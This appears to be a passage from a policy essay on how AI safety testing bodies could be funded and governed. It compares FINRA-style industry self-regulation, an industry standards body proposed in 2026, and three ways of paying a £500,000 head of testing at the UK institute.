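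Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money out of decisions about what counts as safe. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest organisations would do the evaluations. Companies would commit to providing both funding and access to their models for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The group includes Tabassi, who used to be chief AI adviser at NIST, the US centre's parent agency. Their plan is a careful attempt to limit the companies' influence, but it leaves open who would pay the evaluators. Another proposal, scholarships in return for public service, could bring in good graduates but would not attract an experienced head of testing from OpenAI.

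Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. Graham Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) uses the history of banking to make a related argument. He would accept an industry-funded body as part of AI regulation, provided it did not replace public oversight.

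Libertarians worry more about who would control a private body with the power to keep a product off the market. The Cato Institute notes that American stock exchanges largely governed themselves after 1934, with the SEC ready to step in. Congress gave the SEC much more power over them in 1975 because self-regulation had left gaps. Recently a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case. Each increase in public supervision makes such a body more accountable, but also slower and more like a government agency.

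Cato favors several smaller private bodies, each overseen by a federal agency that knows its subject. One might test for cyberattack risks and another for biological risks. Federal officials would keep the power to block a release or impose penalties. This divides power sensibly, but it would make recruitment harder because each body would need its own head of testing, and they would all compete for the same few people.

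Thomas values a private board because the president could not dismiss its members. This is a serious advantage, given that the White House removed Collin Burns from the US centre within days. Critics of FINRA see the same distance from elected officials as a fault. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), which supports a FINRA-style body for AI, cites the charge that such bodies form an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

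The government would still need its own experts if it relied on a private body. Under Thomas's plan, an enlarged US centre would supervise the new body, approve its rules and hear appeals. The centre's scientists would have to find mistakes in the work of people paid $1 million a year, while earning at most about a fifth as much. The best of them would have a strong reason to move to the private body, which could leave the centre with less expertise than it has now.

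### The companies go ahead without a supervisor

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning to start a standards body without the government. OpenAI confirmed the joint work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, with no government oversight. They had at first wanted a federal role, as Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

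The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, to be chief executive, and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, as a possible leader. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that they had not decided whether the body would test models itself. Both people know government well, but neither is best known for building frontier models. Although the companies could spend their own money, they looked for much the same kind of leader as the UK institute had chosen in Henry de Zoete. High salaries would probably matter more for recruiting the scientists who work under the leader.

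This plan lacks the features that give FINRA its authority. Membership would be voluntary, so an AI company could leave whenever it disliked a result, whereas a broker who leaves FINRA can no longer sell securities to the public. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products. If Meta stays out, the new body may have no authority over its models.

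On 29 September Trump and the heads of several companies, including Meta, signed an accord on testing. It calls for each company to have an outside auditor check its safety controls and a board committee oversee the results. The accord is not legally binding and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It could create well-paid work for independent testers, but each company would choose its own, an arrangement that did much damage in credit ratings.

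### Hiring the head of testing

The table shows how the UK institute might pay the head of testing £500,000 a year. We assume that for the loan, the institute contributes £145,000, its highest ordinary technical salary, and that for the industry body, three companies share the cost equally.

| | Loan from a non-profit | Separate public pay scale | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by the institute | £145,000 | £500,000 | Nothing |
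| Paid by others | £355,000 from a donor | Nothing | About £167,000 from each company |
| Who could end her job | The institute or the non-profit | The institute | The body's board |
| Main threat to independence | The donor's investments | Pressure from ministers | Pressure from the companies |

Suppose she finds that a new Anthropic model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and recommends delaying its release. If she is on loan and her donor owns Anthropic shares, the donor could decline to renew the grant that covers 71% of her salary. The donor might never consider this, but she would know it was possible. Most of that pressure would disappear if the donor paid three years' funding in advance into a trust it did not control, though a donor with no AI investments would be better still.

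If the head of the institution were paid on a public scale, Anthropic could not change her salary. A minister who wanted good relations with the company could still put pressure on her, and might find it easier to dismiss her if her pay had already attracted bad headlines. A fixed term and a duty to publish her main findings would help protect her.

Anthropic could withdraw both its third of the money and its models from a voluntary industry body. Compulsory fees and a public supervisor would prevent both, though Anthropic would still have some influence through the board. She would be better protected from ministers than in the Cabinet Office. That protection matters less in London than in Washington, where an independent board might be worth having even if it gave industry some influence.

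She would still have to deal with any vested shares under all three options. A salary of £500,000 might make up for the shares she loses by resigning, but it would not remove her interest in those she already owns. In return for the higher salary, the government could ask her to sell all her AI holdings and wait a year before returning to a company she had tested, terms that few candidates would accept for £145,000.

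The separate public scale is the best choice for one person, or even five. Five such salaries would cost £2.5 million, less than 4% of the institute's budget, and no donor or company would have to be involved. Fifty would cost £25 million, or 38% of the budget, so the government would need either much more tax money or a levy on the industry. If it chose a levy, it could follow the example of the banking regulators and make the companies pay while keeping the testers as public employees.
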